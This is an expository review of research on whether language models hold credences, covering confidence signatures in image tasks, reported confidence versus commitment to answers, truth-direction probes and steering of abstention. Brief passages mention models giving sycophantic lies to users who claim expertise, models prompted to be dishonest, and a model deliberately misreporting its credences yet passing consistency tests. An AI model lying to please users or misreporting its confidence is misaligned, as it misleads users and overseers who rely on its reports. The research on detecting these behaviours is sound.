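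Different wordings of a question might give similar results because they all get fairly accurate answers. Accurate answers will agree with one another even if only the truth connects them. A researcher can test this explanation by looking only at false propositions. Suppose that each of two wordings gets a "yes" for 20 per cent of them. If only the truth connected the answers, both would get a "yes" for 4 per cent. If both do so for 15 per cent, the model often makes the same mistakes under both wordings, which accuracy cannot explain.

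Language models repeat some of their mistakes. Meyer and colleagues found that DeepSeek Flash got 9 of the 99 trivia questions wrong, and that for 4 of the 9 it gave the same wrong answer in all three further attempts. If each attempt had an independent 9 per cent chance of being wrong, whatever the question, three more errors in a row would follow a given error less than one time in a thousand. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated 2 of its 8 errors. Each question was asked in only one wording, so the results don't show whether the errors persist across wordings. The study is also small, but it gives reason to doubt that agreement between answers depends only on accuracy.

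The mistakes might come from the training text. If many web pages repeat a false claim about a lake, a model may affirm the claim however the question is worded. This alone is no objection to realism, since people also get beliefs from what they read. It becomes an objection if the model learned its answer to each wording separately. For example, a model might have learned one answer from an encyclopedia and another from a quiz, and the two answers might agree only because the sources do.

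One way to test this would be to compare two language models trained on much the same text. Suppose the answers to two wordings correlate at 0.8 within each model. If the correlation is also 0.8 when the two answers come from different models, the agreement is not evidence of anything specific to either model. If it is only 0.5, each model has tendencies of its own that persist across wordings, as a realist would expect. This result would still not show whether those tendencies depend on one internal state or on several that developed together.

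Training text can also make a model consistent in a way that does not extend to the rest of its behavior. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) reports that language models give similar scores to questionnaire items designed to measure the same value or personality trait. The value or trait an item was meant to measure accounted for about half of the variance in the models' scores on two well-known questionnaires. This pattern disappeared when the researchers analyzed how likely the models were to generate particular pieces of text. The models may have recognized which items belonged together and answered accordingly, without having the trait.

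Smolin and Wilder's results are less open to this explanation, because a model has to connect a bet about a patient with a request for a probability, across patients whose profiles differ in many details. But the model could still do a separate calculation from the same profile for each kind of prompt. Adding new evidence to the prompt would better test whether the answers come from separate memories, since no memorized answer could already take it into account, but it would not rule out separate calculations that all respond sensibly to the evidence.

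Yamin and colleagues prove how much such tests can show when researchers make no assumptions about what a model values. For a single decision task, they consider two conditions. The decisions must contain no information about the outcome beyond the stated probability, and they must shift in a consistent direction as that probability rises. If a model meets both, some approximately rational agent who really held the stated probabilities would produce the same pattern of reports and decisions. Yamin and colleagues describe meeting both conditions as close to failing to falsify the belief. A model that deliberately misreported its credences and chose its decisions to match could also pass.

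## Experiments that control the evidence a model sees

When a researcher asks a language model about two lakes, nobody knows how much evidence the model has for either answer. With images, the researcher can set the evidence in advance, for example by drawing one circle slightly larger than another. Neuroscientists use experiments like this to study confidence in rats, which cannot say how sure they are, and have worked out how confidence should change as the evidence gets stronger. In 2026, researchers tested these predictions on language models that accept images.

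### One reading behind the choice and the confidence

Suppose a person looks at two patches of gray noise and says which has the higher contrast. Let Δ be the true difference, positive if the right-hand patch has more contrast. The person's visual system registers Δ with a random error, ε:

d = Δ + ε

The person says "right" if the reading d is positive and "left" if it is negative. The choice is more likely to be correct when d is further from zero, because a reading of 0.1 could easily have the wrong sign, while a reading of 2 probably doesn't. *A mathematical framework for statistical decision confidence* (Hangya, Sanders and Kepecs, 2016) defines confidence as the probability that the choice is correct, given the internal reading. If the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the experiment uses a wide range of differences equally often, this probability is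 0.54 for a reading of 0.1, 0.84 for 1 and 0.98 for 2.

The reading is therefore a latent variable that fixes both the choice and the chance that the choice is right. Nobody can observe it directly, but the theory makes testable predictions. The least obvious is that confidence should rise on correct choices and fall on wrong ones as the evidence gets stronger. The table shows this when the error in the reading has a standard deviation of 1.

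| True difference | Share of choices that are correct | Average size of d when correct | Average size of d when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 69% | 1.01 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 84% | 1.29 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 98% | 2.06 | 0.37 |

When the true difference is 2, the person chooses wrongly only if the random error is larger than 2 in the wrong direction. Such errors are rare and seldom much larger than 2, so the reading usually ends up just past zero. When the difference is 0.5, an ordinary error can cause a wrong choice, and many errors carry the reading well past zero. On a graph, the averages for correct and wrong choices start at the same point and separate as the true difference grows, which neuroscientists call the folded-X pattern.

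Hangya and colleagues' proof requires the rule for turning a reading into confidence to be the same for easy and hard choices, but it doesn't require normally distributed errors. The rule would change if people knew how hard each choice was, so experimenters mix easy and hard choices in random order.

Sanders, Hangya and Kepecs (2016), in *Signatures of a statistical computation in the human sense of confidence*, found the pattern in people. Five people judged which ear was receiving faster clicks, and another 27 judged which of two countries had the larger population. In both tasks, people became less confident in their wrong answers as the choice got easier.

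### Images in place of random error

Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, tested four models. Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 4 12B answered directly, and Gemini Flash 3 reasoned first. The researchers used three tasks with simple images:

- Contrast: which of two patches of noise, side by side, has the higher contrast?
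- Size: which of two circles, one above the other, is larger?
- Shape: is a single shape, somewhere between a square and a circle, more angular or more round?

They treated the difference between the scores (logits) of the two possible answers as a candidate readout of d. This difference is the log-odds of one answer against the other. Its sign shows which answer the model favors, and its size shows how strongly.

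These models do not have the random error that the theory describes, because the same image always produces the same scores. Kumaran and colleagues therefore made many images with the same Δ but different irrelevant features. They drew a new noise pattern for each patch, moved each circle by up to six pixels, and slightly varied the size and position of the single shape. These changes affect the model's scores but not the right answer, so images with equally strong evidence produce different score differences. This variation between images takes the place of the random error between trials.

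If the score difference is a readout of a variable like d, it should have four signatures:

- The model chooses an answer more often as the evidence for it gets stronger.
- The score difference rises steadily with the evidence, from negative when the evidence favors one answer to positive when it favors the other.
- Among images with equally strong evidence, the model is right more often when the score difference is larger in size.
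- As the evidence gets stronger, the size of the score difference rises on correct answers and falls on errors.

The first two show only that the model's scores depend on the evidence. Kumaran and colleagues rely on the other two to show that the scores behave like d.

### Results on simple images and cities

Qwen showed all four signatures in all three tasks. Kumaran and colleagues measured how well a quantity predicts correctness by how often it ranks a correct answer above a wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. Smolin and Wilder scored their predictions in much the same way. On the contrast task, the strength of the evidence scored 0.864, the size of the score difference scored 0.907, and the two together scored 0.926. The score difference therefore contains information about an individual image beyond the image's difficulty.

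On the contrast task, when the difference in contrast grew by 0.1, the size of the score difference rose by about 0.81 if Qwen was right (slope +8.08) and fell by about 0.11 if it was wrong (slope −1.11). On the size task, the slopes were +7.21 for correct answers and −3.70 for errors.

Gemini Flash 3 showed the same pattern on the contrast task, and Gemma 4 showed it on contrast and shape. Kumaran and colleagues left out Gemma 4's answers about size because only 51 per cent were right. The one exception was Gemma 3, whose slope for errors on the contrast task was flat, although a larger score difference still went with more correct answers among equally difficult images. Kumaran and colleagues regard the flat slope as neutral, but the theory predicts a downward slope, so it seems fairer to count this as a small failure.

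They also asked Qwen and Gemma 3 which of two cities had the larger population, using cities of over a million people. As in the question about the lakes, the evidence comes from the model's training instead of an image. Qwen was right only 61.8 per cent of the time, and the ratio of the populations predicted its choices poorly. But the stricter signatures still appeared. Each time the ratio doubled, the size of Qwen's score difference rose by 0.30 on correct answers and fell by 0.15 on errors. For Gemma 3, it rose by 0.68 and fell by 0.59.

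### A preference for one answer

A simple preference for one answer can also produce the two stricter signatures. Suppose a model's score difference equals the evidence plus a constant 1 in favor of "above", with no variation between images of equal strength. At a strength of 0.5, the model correctly says "above" with a score difference of 1.5 when the upper circle is larger, and wrongly says "above" with a score difference of 0.5 when the lower circle is larger. At a strength of 0.9, the score differences are 1.9 and 0.1. Correct answers therefore have larger score differences than errors at each strength, and as strength increases, the score difference rises on correct answers and falls on errors. This happens because the analysis combines images that favor "above" with images that favor "below".

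This matters for the size task, where Qwen would answer "below" for only about one in eight pairs of equal circles. On the contrast task its preference for one answer was much weaker, and the researchers switched which letter stood for the left patch on half of the trials, so a preference for a letter could not be mistaken for a judgment about contrast. The contrast results are therefore the best evidence that Qwen's scores track the images.

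### Withholding answers

Kumaran and colleagues then showed Qwen its own answers about contrast and asked it whether to give each one to the user or abstain. The prompt told it to abstain if it did not think the answer had a 60 per cent chance of being correct, although this would disappoint the user.

When Qwen could abstain, it withheld 87.7 per cent of its answers. Its accuracy was 92.2 per cent before it had that option and 99.95 per cent on the answers it still gave. The score difference predicted its decisions better than the difficulty of the image did. A rule that withholds the answers with the smallest score differences matched Qwen's decisions on 91.6 per cent of trials. This agreement is good but less striking than it looks, because Qwen withheld so many answers that a rule withholding the same share at random would match it on about 78 per cent of trials.

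This is evidence that the score difference guides behavior beyond the original answer, as a credence should, but only through how the differences rank. Of the answers Qwen withheld, 91.2 per cent were right. A model with well-calibrated credences that followed the instruction would have given nearly all of them. Kumaran and colleagues chose 60 per cent because Qwen committed to nearly every answer under more permissive prompts and withheld nearly every answer under stricter ones. The number in the prompt therefore made Qwen more cautious in general, rather than giving it a probability to compare with its own.

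### Blurred scenes

The last experiment used pictures of three-dimensional scenes with objects of different shapes, colors and sizes. Qwen and Gemini Flash 3 were asked whether two groups contained the same number of objects, or whether a certain object was present. The researchers blurred the pictures to make the task harder.

The score difference still predicted which answers were right after controlling for blur, the number of objects and crowding. As the pictures got clearer, it rose on correct answers but did not clearly fall on errors. The slope for errors was roughly flat in three of the four combinations of model and task, and slightly positive when Qwen compared numbers of objects.

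Kumaran and colleagues don't count this as a refutation. Contrast favors one answer or the other, but blur only removes information, and nobody knows how it affects the variable the model uses. The model could also be computing its confidence correctly, but for a different quantity from the one researchers are testing. For example, a model asked which of two items it has seen more often during an experiment might be unable to separate this from how familiar the items already were. Its confidence might then be right for total familiarity but lack the signatures when researchers compare it with the number of times each item appeared. The model might also ignore relevant information or combine it badly, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

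There is another reason not to expect confidence on errors to fall as the evidence gets stronger. Rausch and Zehetleitner (2019), in *The folded X-pattern is not necessarily a statistical signature of decision confidence*, show that if people can tell how hard a choice is, their confidence should rise with the strength of the evidence even when they are wrong. Blur is easy to see, so a model that took it into account would be less confident in all its answers about a blurred picture, right or wrong.

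These reasons are good, but they mean the blurred scenes could not have tested the theory, because a falling slope would have fitted a model that ignores the blur and a rising slope would have fitted one that allows for it.

### A probability or a quantity of evidence

Even where all four signatures are present, the score difference may not represent a probability and might only measure how much evidence there is. The same amount of evidence can support different probabilities when its reliability changes. Suppose readings center on +1 when the right patch has more contrast and on −1 when the left one does, with errors of standard deviation 1. A reading of 1 then makes "right" 7.4 times as likely as "left", a probability of 0.88. In a harder task, where the readings center on +0.25 and −0.25, the same reading makes "right" only 1.6 times as likely, a probability of 0.62. Someone whose confidence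 is a probability should be less sure in the harder task, while someone who goes by the raw reading should be equally sure in both.

People seem to base their confidence on the raw reading. Xue, Shekhar and Rahnev (2024), in *Challenging the Bayesian confidence hypothesis in perceptual decision-making*, estimated how large a reading people needed to report each level of confidence. In the first of three experiments, 20 people each made 2,800 judgments about which way a pattern tilted, at three levels of difficulty. The readings needed for the same confidence changed by 0.09 on a relative scale between hard and easy conditions, while the corresponding log-odds changed by 0.44. The result was similar when the researchers told people how hard each judgment would be, or kept the difficulty the same for 120 judgments in a row.

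Kumaran and colleagues acknowledge that their signatures cannot settle this for language models. A probability and a raw reading rank the images in the same order, and the signatures depend only on that ranking. *Comparing Bayesian and non-Bayesian accounts of human confidence reports* makes a similar objection to Sanders and colleagues' experiment, and argues that researchers must vary both how reliable the evidence is and which answer it favors.

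The folded-X pattern is also compatible with many ways of calculating confidence. *Using artificial neural networks to reveal the human confidence computation* (2025) compared the ratings of 60 people with seven rules applied to neural networks. All seven predicted that confidence would fall on errors as the task got easier. The rule based on the probability of being correct got the direction right but the level much too high, predicting average ratings of 3.95 and 3.92 on errors where people gave 2.74 and 2.68. Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, show that the pattern can arise when a separate process evaluates the choice, instead of one variable producing both the choice and the confidence. Kumaran and colleagues contrast a readout of a latent variable with a heuristic score, but the signatures cannot rule out every heuristic. They claim only that the score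 difference behaves as if it reflected such a variable, not that the models carry out the theory's calculation.

In *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026) gave four small models a question, along with a passage and a picture that supported different answers. For example, the passage might describe a gray sky while the picture showed a blue one. They varied the reliability of the evidence by replacing some of the words in the passage with random ones, blurring the picture, or doing both.

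If a model treats the two sources as independent evidence, their effects on the log-odds should add up. Suppose "gray" has log-odds of 0.5 with neither source, 2 with only the passage and −1.5 with only the picture. The passage adds 1.5 and the picture subtracts 2, so with both sources the log-odds should be 0.5 + 1.5 − 2 = 0. Barua and colleagues gave each source its own weight and estimated the weights from cases where at most one source was degraded. They then predicted the answers to new questions where both sources were degraded.

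The weighted predictions accounted for 69 to 86 per cent of the variance in the models' log-odds. Simple addition without weights accounted for 48 to 72 per cent, and a rule that follows whichever source gives the more extreme answer accounted for 45 to 61 per cent. This is some evidence that the sizes of the log-odds matter as well as their order, because adding them would otherwise predict poorly. But the predictions were better with weights, which means that evidence counted for more or less in combination than alone, depending on whether it came from words or a picture. And since neither answer was correct, the experiment can't show whether a given log-odds goes with the same chance of being right when the evidence is poor.

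### The answer and what lies behind it

These experiments give some support to a realist reading of credence. The score difference depends on which patch has more contrast, regardless of which letter labels that patch, so it reflects more than the answer token. But each task used essentially one wording, so the experiments don't show that a single value underlies the answers to differently worded questions.

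The city task comes closest to testing whether a credence exists before anyone asks for it. Qwen's information about the two populations must be in its weights. But its training data may never have included a comparison of those two cities, and it might compute its confidence only when asked. That would be compatible with a realism on which the weights determine how confident the model will be, but not with one on which they already contain a credence for every pair.

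The experiments offer less support for the claim that a credence causes the answers. These models choose the answer with the higher score, so the sign of the score difference must match the choice. The realist's latent variable would have to be earlier in the network and produce the scores, but for most images the scores are the only indicator of it that Kumaran and colleagues measured. A common cause needs at least two effects, and the decision to withhold an answer provides a second one only for Qwen on the contrast task.

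### Reported confidence and the decision to commit

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) compares several indicators for the same answer. Eight models answered a question and then, in a separate step, rated their confidence. Nothing in this stage mentioned abstaining. Later, each model saw its answer again and decided whether to show it to a user or say "I don't know". For models that answer without reasoning first, Kumaran also calculated confidence from the probabilities of the answer tokens.

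Kumaran measured how well each kind of confidence predicted whether the answer was right and whether the model decided to withhold it, on a scale where guessing again scores 0.5. Reported confidence predicted the decision better than it predicted correctness, by 0.16 on average. This held both for models that reason first and for those that don't. For token probabilities in the models that answer directly, the average gap was only about 0.015.

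Reported confidence could produce this gap even if it measured only the chance of being right. If a model withholds every answer it rates below 70 per cent, for example, its ratings will predict its decisions perfectly but predict correctness only as well as the model can judge it. Kumaran therefore removed the part of reported confidence that token probabilities could account for and tested what was left. The remainder should predict nothing if it is only noise, and should predict correctness if it is extra information about the truth.

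| What remains after removing the shared part | Predicts correctness | Predicts withholding |
|---|---|---|
| Reported confidence | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Token probabilities | 0.69 | 0.63 |

The figures are medians for the four models that answer directly, on two sets of questions. The remaining part of reported confidence predicted the decision but not correctness. Kumaran concludes that reported confidence mainly reflects how ready a model is to commit to its answer.

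This is less damaging to a realist than it may seem, because a credence has to guide action but does not have to be accurate. Kumaran grants that a subjective estimate can be badly calibrated and still count as confidence. A model that reports high confidence in a wrong answer and then commits to it behaves as someone with a mistaken belief would. The harder problem is that token probabilities contain information about correctness that reported confidence lacks, and they also help to predict the decision. The decision therefore seems to depend on at least two quantities, and a realist would have to say which of them is the credence.

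The contrast between reports and token probabilities may partly come from the method. Reporting confidence and deciding whether to commit both require a model to assess an answer it has already given, while token probabilities are measured as it answers. The two assessments may share a bias, as questions with similar wording can.

The result also differs from that of Smolin and Wilder, who found that a second latent number hardly improved their predictions. They asked models about outside events, such as whether a patient had kidney disease, whereas Kumaran asked models about their own answers. A model could have one degree of belief about the patient and still use several signals to judge its own answers.

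Kumaran also found signs of the later decision in Gemma 4 31B's activations just after the answer, before the model had seen any mention of abstaining. A classifier trained on these activations predicted the decision with a score of 0.94 but correctness with only 0.66. Changing the activations along a direction linked to reported confidence also changed how often the model withheld its answers, so the activations affect the decision rather than merely correlating with it.

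## Evidence from inside the model

The classifier that Kumaran trained on Gemma's activations is a probe, and changing activations to see what happens to the output is called activation steering. Researchers have used both methods to look for an internal state that could be a language model's credence. They have found states that separate true statements from false ones, and states that change whether a model stands by its answer. It is harder to tell whether any one of these states does everything a realist expects of a credence.

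### Reading activations and changing them

A language model passes each token of a prompt through a series of layers, and at every layer the token has its own list of thousands of activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability. To train one, researchers give the model statements they know to be true or false, record the activations, and adjust the weights until the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible.

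Suppose the list had only two activations, 1.0 and 0.8, and the weights were 2 and −1. The total would be 1.2, a log-odds that corresponds to a probability of 0.77. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and the total measures how far the activations lie along it. If the total is high for true statements and low for false ones, researchers call the direction a truth direction.

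The 0.77 is the chance that the statement is true given the activations, which is not yet the model's credence. A forecaster can similarly estimate the chance of rain from a barometer without assuming that the barometer has beliefs about the weather.

Steering adds a fixed list of numbers, the steering vector, to the activations while the model runs. Adding 0.5 to the first activation in the example would raise the total to 2.2 and the probe's probability to 0.90. That increase follows from arithmetic alone, but the model's answer changes only if its later layers use that activation, which researchers have to test by experiment.

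### Four standards for a belief

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards for calling an internal state a representation of belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy requires the decoded values to be right on questions the model should be able to answer. For credences, Herrmann and Levinstein would check this with a strictly proper scoring rule, such as the squared-error rule that Yamin and colleagues described to their models. Under that rule, someone who reports x loses (1 − x)² if the proposition is true and x² if it is false. A person with a credence of 0.77 expects to lose 0.177 by reporting 0.77 and 0.194 by reporting 0.90.

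Researchers can test a probe's accuracy only on settled facts, where the true statements are nearly always the ones that are widely believed or easy to check online. A probe may be detecting one of those properties instead of truth. Several groups reported accurate truth probes in 2022 and 2023, but one that scored over 80 per cent on common facts fell to between 40 and 60 per cent when Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France".

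Coherence requires that credences in a proposition and its denial add up to 1, and that rewording a sentence not change its value. The four wordings of the question about Lake Baikal should therefore give nearly the same internal value, even if the answers differ. Coherence is not enough by itself either, because what most Westerners believe is also fairly coherent.

Uniformity requires one decoding method to work across subjects such as lakes, arithmetic and medicine. Herrmann and Levinstein call this a pragmatic requirement. A model might track truth differently for each subject, but then it would have no single representation of belief for researchers to find.

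Use requires the model to rely on the state when it works out what to say. In one of their examples, a model has to recommend something to carry in the rain: an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If researchers push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false and it then recommends the newspaper, that is evidence of use. The test is harder to apply in general because nobody knows a model's overall aims, and an honest model and a deceitful one could use the same belief to produce opposite answers.

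### Whether a truth direction carries over

Most of the recent studies score probes on the same scale as the image experiments, where guessing gets 0.5.

In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested ten models on statements altered with typing errors, negation, unusual word order, or translation into French and Spanish. They trained new probes on each altered set, so a low score would mean that the activations no longer separated true statements from false ones. For Llama 3.1 8B, the probes scored at least 0.96 on simple statements, but the scores fell as the text became less like ordinary writing. They fell about four times as steeply on a set of exam questions, and they still fell when the researchers kept only questions the model had answered correctly.

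Some loss is reasonable, since anyone reading a garbled sentence should be less sure what it claims. The probes also held up better than the model's own answers. On the simple statements, the probability that the model gave to "true" lost its ability to separate true from false about 1.4 times as fast as the probes did. The activations therefore contained something steadier than the answers, as a realist would expect, but it still changed too much with rewording to count as one value.

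*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that some models have no consistent truth direction, and that whether a model has one is closely related to its capability. Smolin and Wilder's single latent number likewise fitted the most capable models best.

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B bare statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and then the same statements after the question "Is the following correct?" For simple facts, the truth directions learned from the two formats were almost at right angles, but directions learned under differently worded questions were closely aligned. These results are easier to reconcile with the realist view that a question leads the model to form a credence than with the realist view that the model makes the same assessment whenever it reads a sentence.

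The layer mattered too. In layers 4 to 10, a probe trained on statements like the one about Paris scored close to 0 on negated statements, so it ranked nearly all of them the wrong way round. It may have detected only whether the city and the country belonged together. By the middle layers, it worked on both affirmative and negated statements.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) used five kinds of statement in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, which were true or false by definition, as a matter of fact, by logic, in fiction or in ethics. They worked mainly with Llama 3.3 70B. They also collected two kinds of lie. For sycophantic lies, they asked the model an exam question, asked it again with a user who claimed expertise and preferred another answer, and kept the cases where the model changed its answer. For the second kind, they told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so that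 a true statement went against what the user expected.

| Study | Probe trained on | Tested on | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poulis and colleagues | One-step sums, such as 37 + 15 = 52 | Facts about cities | 0.96 |
| Poulis and colleagues | Counting how many of two cities are in a country | The same with five cities | 0.57 |
| Poulis and colleagues | Counting with five cities | Counting with five cities | 0.82 |
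| Ying and colleagues | One of the five kinds of truth | Sycophantic lies | About 0.55 |
| Ying and colleagues | Statements by a model pretending to be dishonest | The five kinds of truth | About 0.28 |

The first result is impressive because sums and cities have little in common except that statements about them can be true or false. The second is a real failure of uniformity. The 0.82 shows that the activations contained information about the five-city statements, but the other probe used the wrong direction to read it.

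The sycophancy result is harder to interpret. If a user with a doctorate in mathematics prefers answer A, that preference is some evidence for A, so the model may have come to believe A. In that case its answer would not be a lie, and a probe for credence should not treat it as one.

Ying and colleagues also trained one probe on all the kinds of statement and lie together, and it did well on every kind, so the separate probes had missed a general direction. A probe's failure to carry over from one kind to another is therefore weak evidence that a model has no general truth direction. The angle between two directions is also an unreliable guide to how well probes carry over. It accounted for only 56 per cent of the variation, compared with 98 per cent for a measure that ignores directions in which the activations hardly vary.

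However, when Ying and colleagues steered along the general direction, which came closest to uniformity, the model became slightly worse at preferring correct answers. It improved when they steered along directions specific to one kind of truth. A realist about credence needs one state that meets the standards of both uniformity and use, and none of these directions did.

### Information that a model does not use

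A probe can succeed even if the model does not use the information the probe detects. Each layer passes on a great deal of information, and researchers fit the probe's weights using statements they already know to be true or false. The model may have no later step that uses the direction the probe found.

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) showed Gemma 3 27B a trivia question with its own earlier answer and asked it to rate its confidence in words such as "Almost certain". Probes could decode both the rating and the correctness of the answer from activations at many tokens. Steering the activations changed the rating at only a few of these tokens, chiefly the line break right after the answer and the colon just before the rating. At the token after that line break, probes still worked but steering had no effect.

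The model seems to store its confidence at the line break. Steering worked in earlier layers there than at the colon. In a version with a short prompt, about 21 per cent of ratings changed when the researchers stopped the colon from using information from the line break. Stopping it from using information from the question and answer changed only about 10 per cent, no more than a control did.

This result supports part of the realist's claim that a credence exists before anyone asks for it. A language model cannot see later text, so at the line break it had no indication that a request for a rating was coming. But the model had already read the question and the answer, so the experiment does not show that it had any confidence before reading the question.

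The researchers also copied the activations at the line break from a question on which Gemma had low confidence into a run on a question where it had high confidence. Gemma's confidence rating fell, although the second question and answer were unchanged. The copied activations carried a degree of confidence that was not tied to either question. In Chalmers's terms, this state could supply the degree of a credence, but something else in the model would have to supply the proposition.

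### Steering a model's confidence

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, March 2026) is the fullest attempt to show that a model acts on its confidence. The researchers gave 1,000 four-choice factual questions to GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. They left out Llama 3.1 70B because it abstained only 4 per cent of the time.

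| Phase | Task | Models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Choose one of four answers | All four |
| 2 | Choose one of the same answers, or abstain | All four |
| 3 | Repeat phase 2 on 500 questions while the researchers steer the activations | Gemma 3 27B |
| 4 | Abstain if less confident than a stated threshold | All four |

In phase 1 they measured confidence in two ways. The first was the probability the model gave to its chosen answer, rescaled to match how often such answers were right. The second was verbal confidence, the model's rating of its answer in a separate run, on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Nothing in phase 1 mentioned abstaining.

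In phase 2, GPT-4o abstained on 56.6 per cent of questions, and its accuracy on the rest was 69.1 per cent, up from 63.7 per cent in phase 1. It was about 12 percentage points less likely to abstain when its answer probability in phase 1 was 0.1 higher. This effect was roughly ten times as large as the effects of the question's difficulty, its subject matter and wording, or the ease of finding relevant text on Wikipedia.

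For phase 3, the researchers took questions that Gemma had answered correctly in phase 2. For each one, they calculated a margin by subtracting the probability of abstaining from the probability of its best answer. They averaged the activations at the last token of the prompt separately for 25 questions with large margins and 25 with small ones. The difference between the two averages was the steering vector. They scaled it to 3 per cent of the typical size of the activations, multiplied it by a factor between 0.5 and 2, and added it at one layer at a time.

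Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28 per cent of the questions. Averaged over layers 30 to 40, the strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5 per cent, and the strongest towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0 per cent. Accuracy on the questions it answered was 59.2 per cent with the low-confidence steering and 53.7 per cent with the high-confidence steering, so about half of the additional answers were right.

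A mediation analysis divides an intervention's effect among its possible routes. Steering could change Gemma's confidence, shifting probability from abstaining to the answers, or it could change Gemma's policy, meaning how readily it abstained at a given level of confidence. One unit of steering lowered the log-odds of abstaining by 0.82. The researchers attributed 67 per cent of this effect to the shift in confidence and 26 per cent to the change in policy. After they adjusted for question difficulty, the share for confidence was 71 per cent.

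The 67 per cent is less informative than it looks. Gemma always gave its most probable option, so it abstained exactly when abstaining was more probable than any of the four answers. The researchers measured the shift in confidence as the change in the gap between those probabilities. This is close to measuring the decision on a finer scale, so anything that made Gemma less inclined to abstain would have appeared as a shift in confidence.

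The steering vector has a similar problem, because the margin used to build it includes the probability of abstaining. The probability of the best answer could also rise without Gemma becoming any surer which of the four answers was right. Without steering, that probability averaged 0.37, and the probability of abstaining averaged 0.25. If steering only removed the option to abstain and divided its 0.25 among the answers in proportion to their probabilities, the probability of the best answer would rise to 0.49.

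Phase 3 shows that changing activations midway through the network can raise or lower abstention smoothly over a wide range. This is good evidence that the model uses the state, but much weaker evidence that the state is confidence in an answer.

Phase 4 tested whether the models could compare their confidence with a numerical threshold. GPT-4o did so only roughly. When its answer probability was 0.80, it was equally likely to answer or abstain at a threshold of 46 per cent, whereas an exact comparison would put that point at 80 per cent. A one-point rise in confidence offset a 1.8-point rise in the threshold for GPT-4o, 0.66 for Gemma and 1.05 for DeepSeek. For a model that took both numbers at face value, it would offset one point.

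With the prompt that worked for GPT-4o, Gemma abstained less than 5 per cent of the time until the threshold reached 80 per cent. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases and chose the one that worked best. If wording matters this much, a steering effect found under one wording may not occur under another.

### Two signals for one decision

Verbal confidence predicted abstention in all four models, even after the researchers controlled for answer probability. Answer probability also improved on predictions made from verbal confidence alone. The two measures had a correlation of only 0.3 to 0.4, and verbal confidence was a worse predictor of whether an answer was correct.

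A realist can still posit a single credence behind both measures. Suppose two imprecise thermometers hang in the same lake, and people swim when the water feels warm. Each thermometer will help to predict how many people swim, even when we know the other's reading, because each corrects some of the other's errors. Likewise, two noisy measures of one credence would each help to predict abstention.

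But if that credence tracks the truth, both signs should also help predict which answers are right. In Kumaran's later study, adding reported confidence to the answer probabilities barely improved predictions of correctness.

Kumaran also looked for two signals inside Gemma 4 31B. One steering vector came from the difference between answers with high and low reported confidence, and another from the difference between answers with high and low answer probabilities. The two vectors overlapped only partly, and Kumaran removed from each the part it shared with the other. Steering with what remained of either vector changed how often the model withheld answers. Gemma 3's two vectors were too similar to separate this way, so some models may come closer than others to having a single signal.

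The direction in Gemma 4 that best predicted withholding was at right angles to the one that best predicted correctness. Given what Ying and colleagues found about angles, this is only weak evidence that the two are separate. More tellingly, answers formed two clusters along the withholding direction, and the smaller one held 15.7 per cent of them, close to the 15.3 per cent the model went on to withhold. The clusters look more like a decision already made than a degree of belief. But the gap between the clusters may be somewhat exaggerated, because Kumaran chose the direction that best separated the two groups.

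The realist's best reply is that a decision to withhold an answer depends on more than credence. Two people may both be 77 per cent sure of an answer, and only the one who hates making mistakes keeps quiet. One internal signal could then be the credence and the other something like caution. The answer probability is the better candidate for the credence, since it tracks correctness more closely.

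If this reply is right and reported confidence mixes credence with caution, then asking a language model how confident it is does not measure its credence alone, even though this is the most natural question to include in a prompt ensemble. Averaging over many such prompts would not remove the caution, just as averaging over similar wordings did not remove the preference for "no". To separate credence from caution, a researcher would need a measurement model with two latent variables and some prompts whose answers depend on only one of them.

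### What manipulation proves

The philosopher Ian Hacking argued in 1983 that electrons are real because physicists can manipulate them to produce effects. For example, physicists spray electrons onto a metal ball to change its charge, then use the ball to study something else. A realist could make the same argument about a language model's confidence, since researchers can now increase it and make the model answer more questions.

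The argument shows that the steered state exists and has effects, which was likely for any list of activations, but it doesn't show what the state is. Steering might change a model's behavior without changing its credence, just as a glass of wine may lead someone to attempt more questions in a pub quiz without making them surer of the answers.

Steering could change a model's answers without changing its credence. Kumaran and colleagues added the same vector on all 500 questions, regardless of topic, and it made Gemma more likely to give whichever answer it already favored. The prompt also included the advice that it was "better to be safe than sorry", so the vector could have changed Gemma's caution or its tendency to answer instead of its credence in any proposition.

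In their study of verbal confidence, the researchers ruled out one version of this worry. They checked that no answer contained hedging words such as "maybe", so the steering vectors could not simply have captured a cautious style in the answers. But a model can still be reluctant to stand by an answer without hedges.

Hacking's argument is stronger when physicists use electrons to investigate something other than electrons. The equivalent here would be to take a vector from one task and predict its effects on a different one. Kumaran's later study partly does this, because a vector built from ratings changed a decision that came afterwards. But both tasks asked the model to assess its own answer. If a vector also changed the model's bets, plans and advice about the two lakes, it would be much harder to explain as willingness to answer.

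### The missing experiment

A realist needs to run the structural test with steering instead of added evidence, by shifting one internal quantity and checking whether the answers to all the wordings move in proportion to their loadings.

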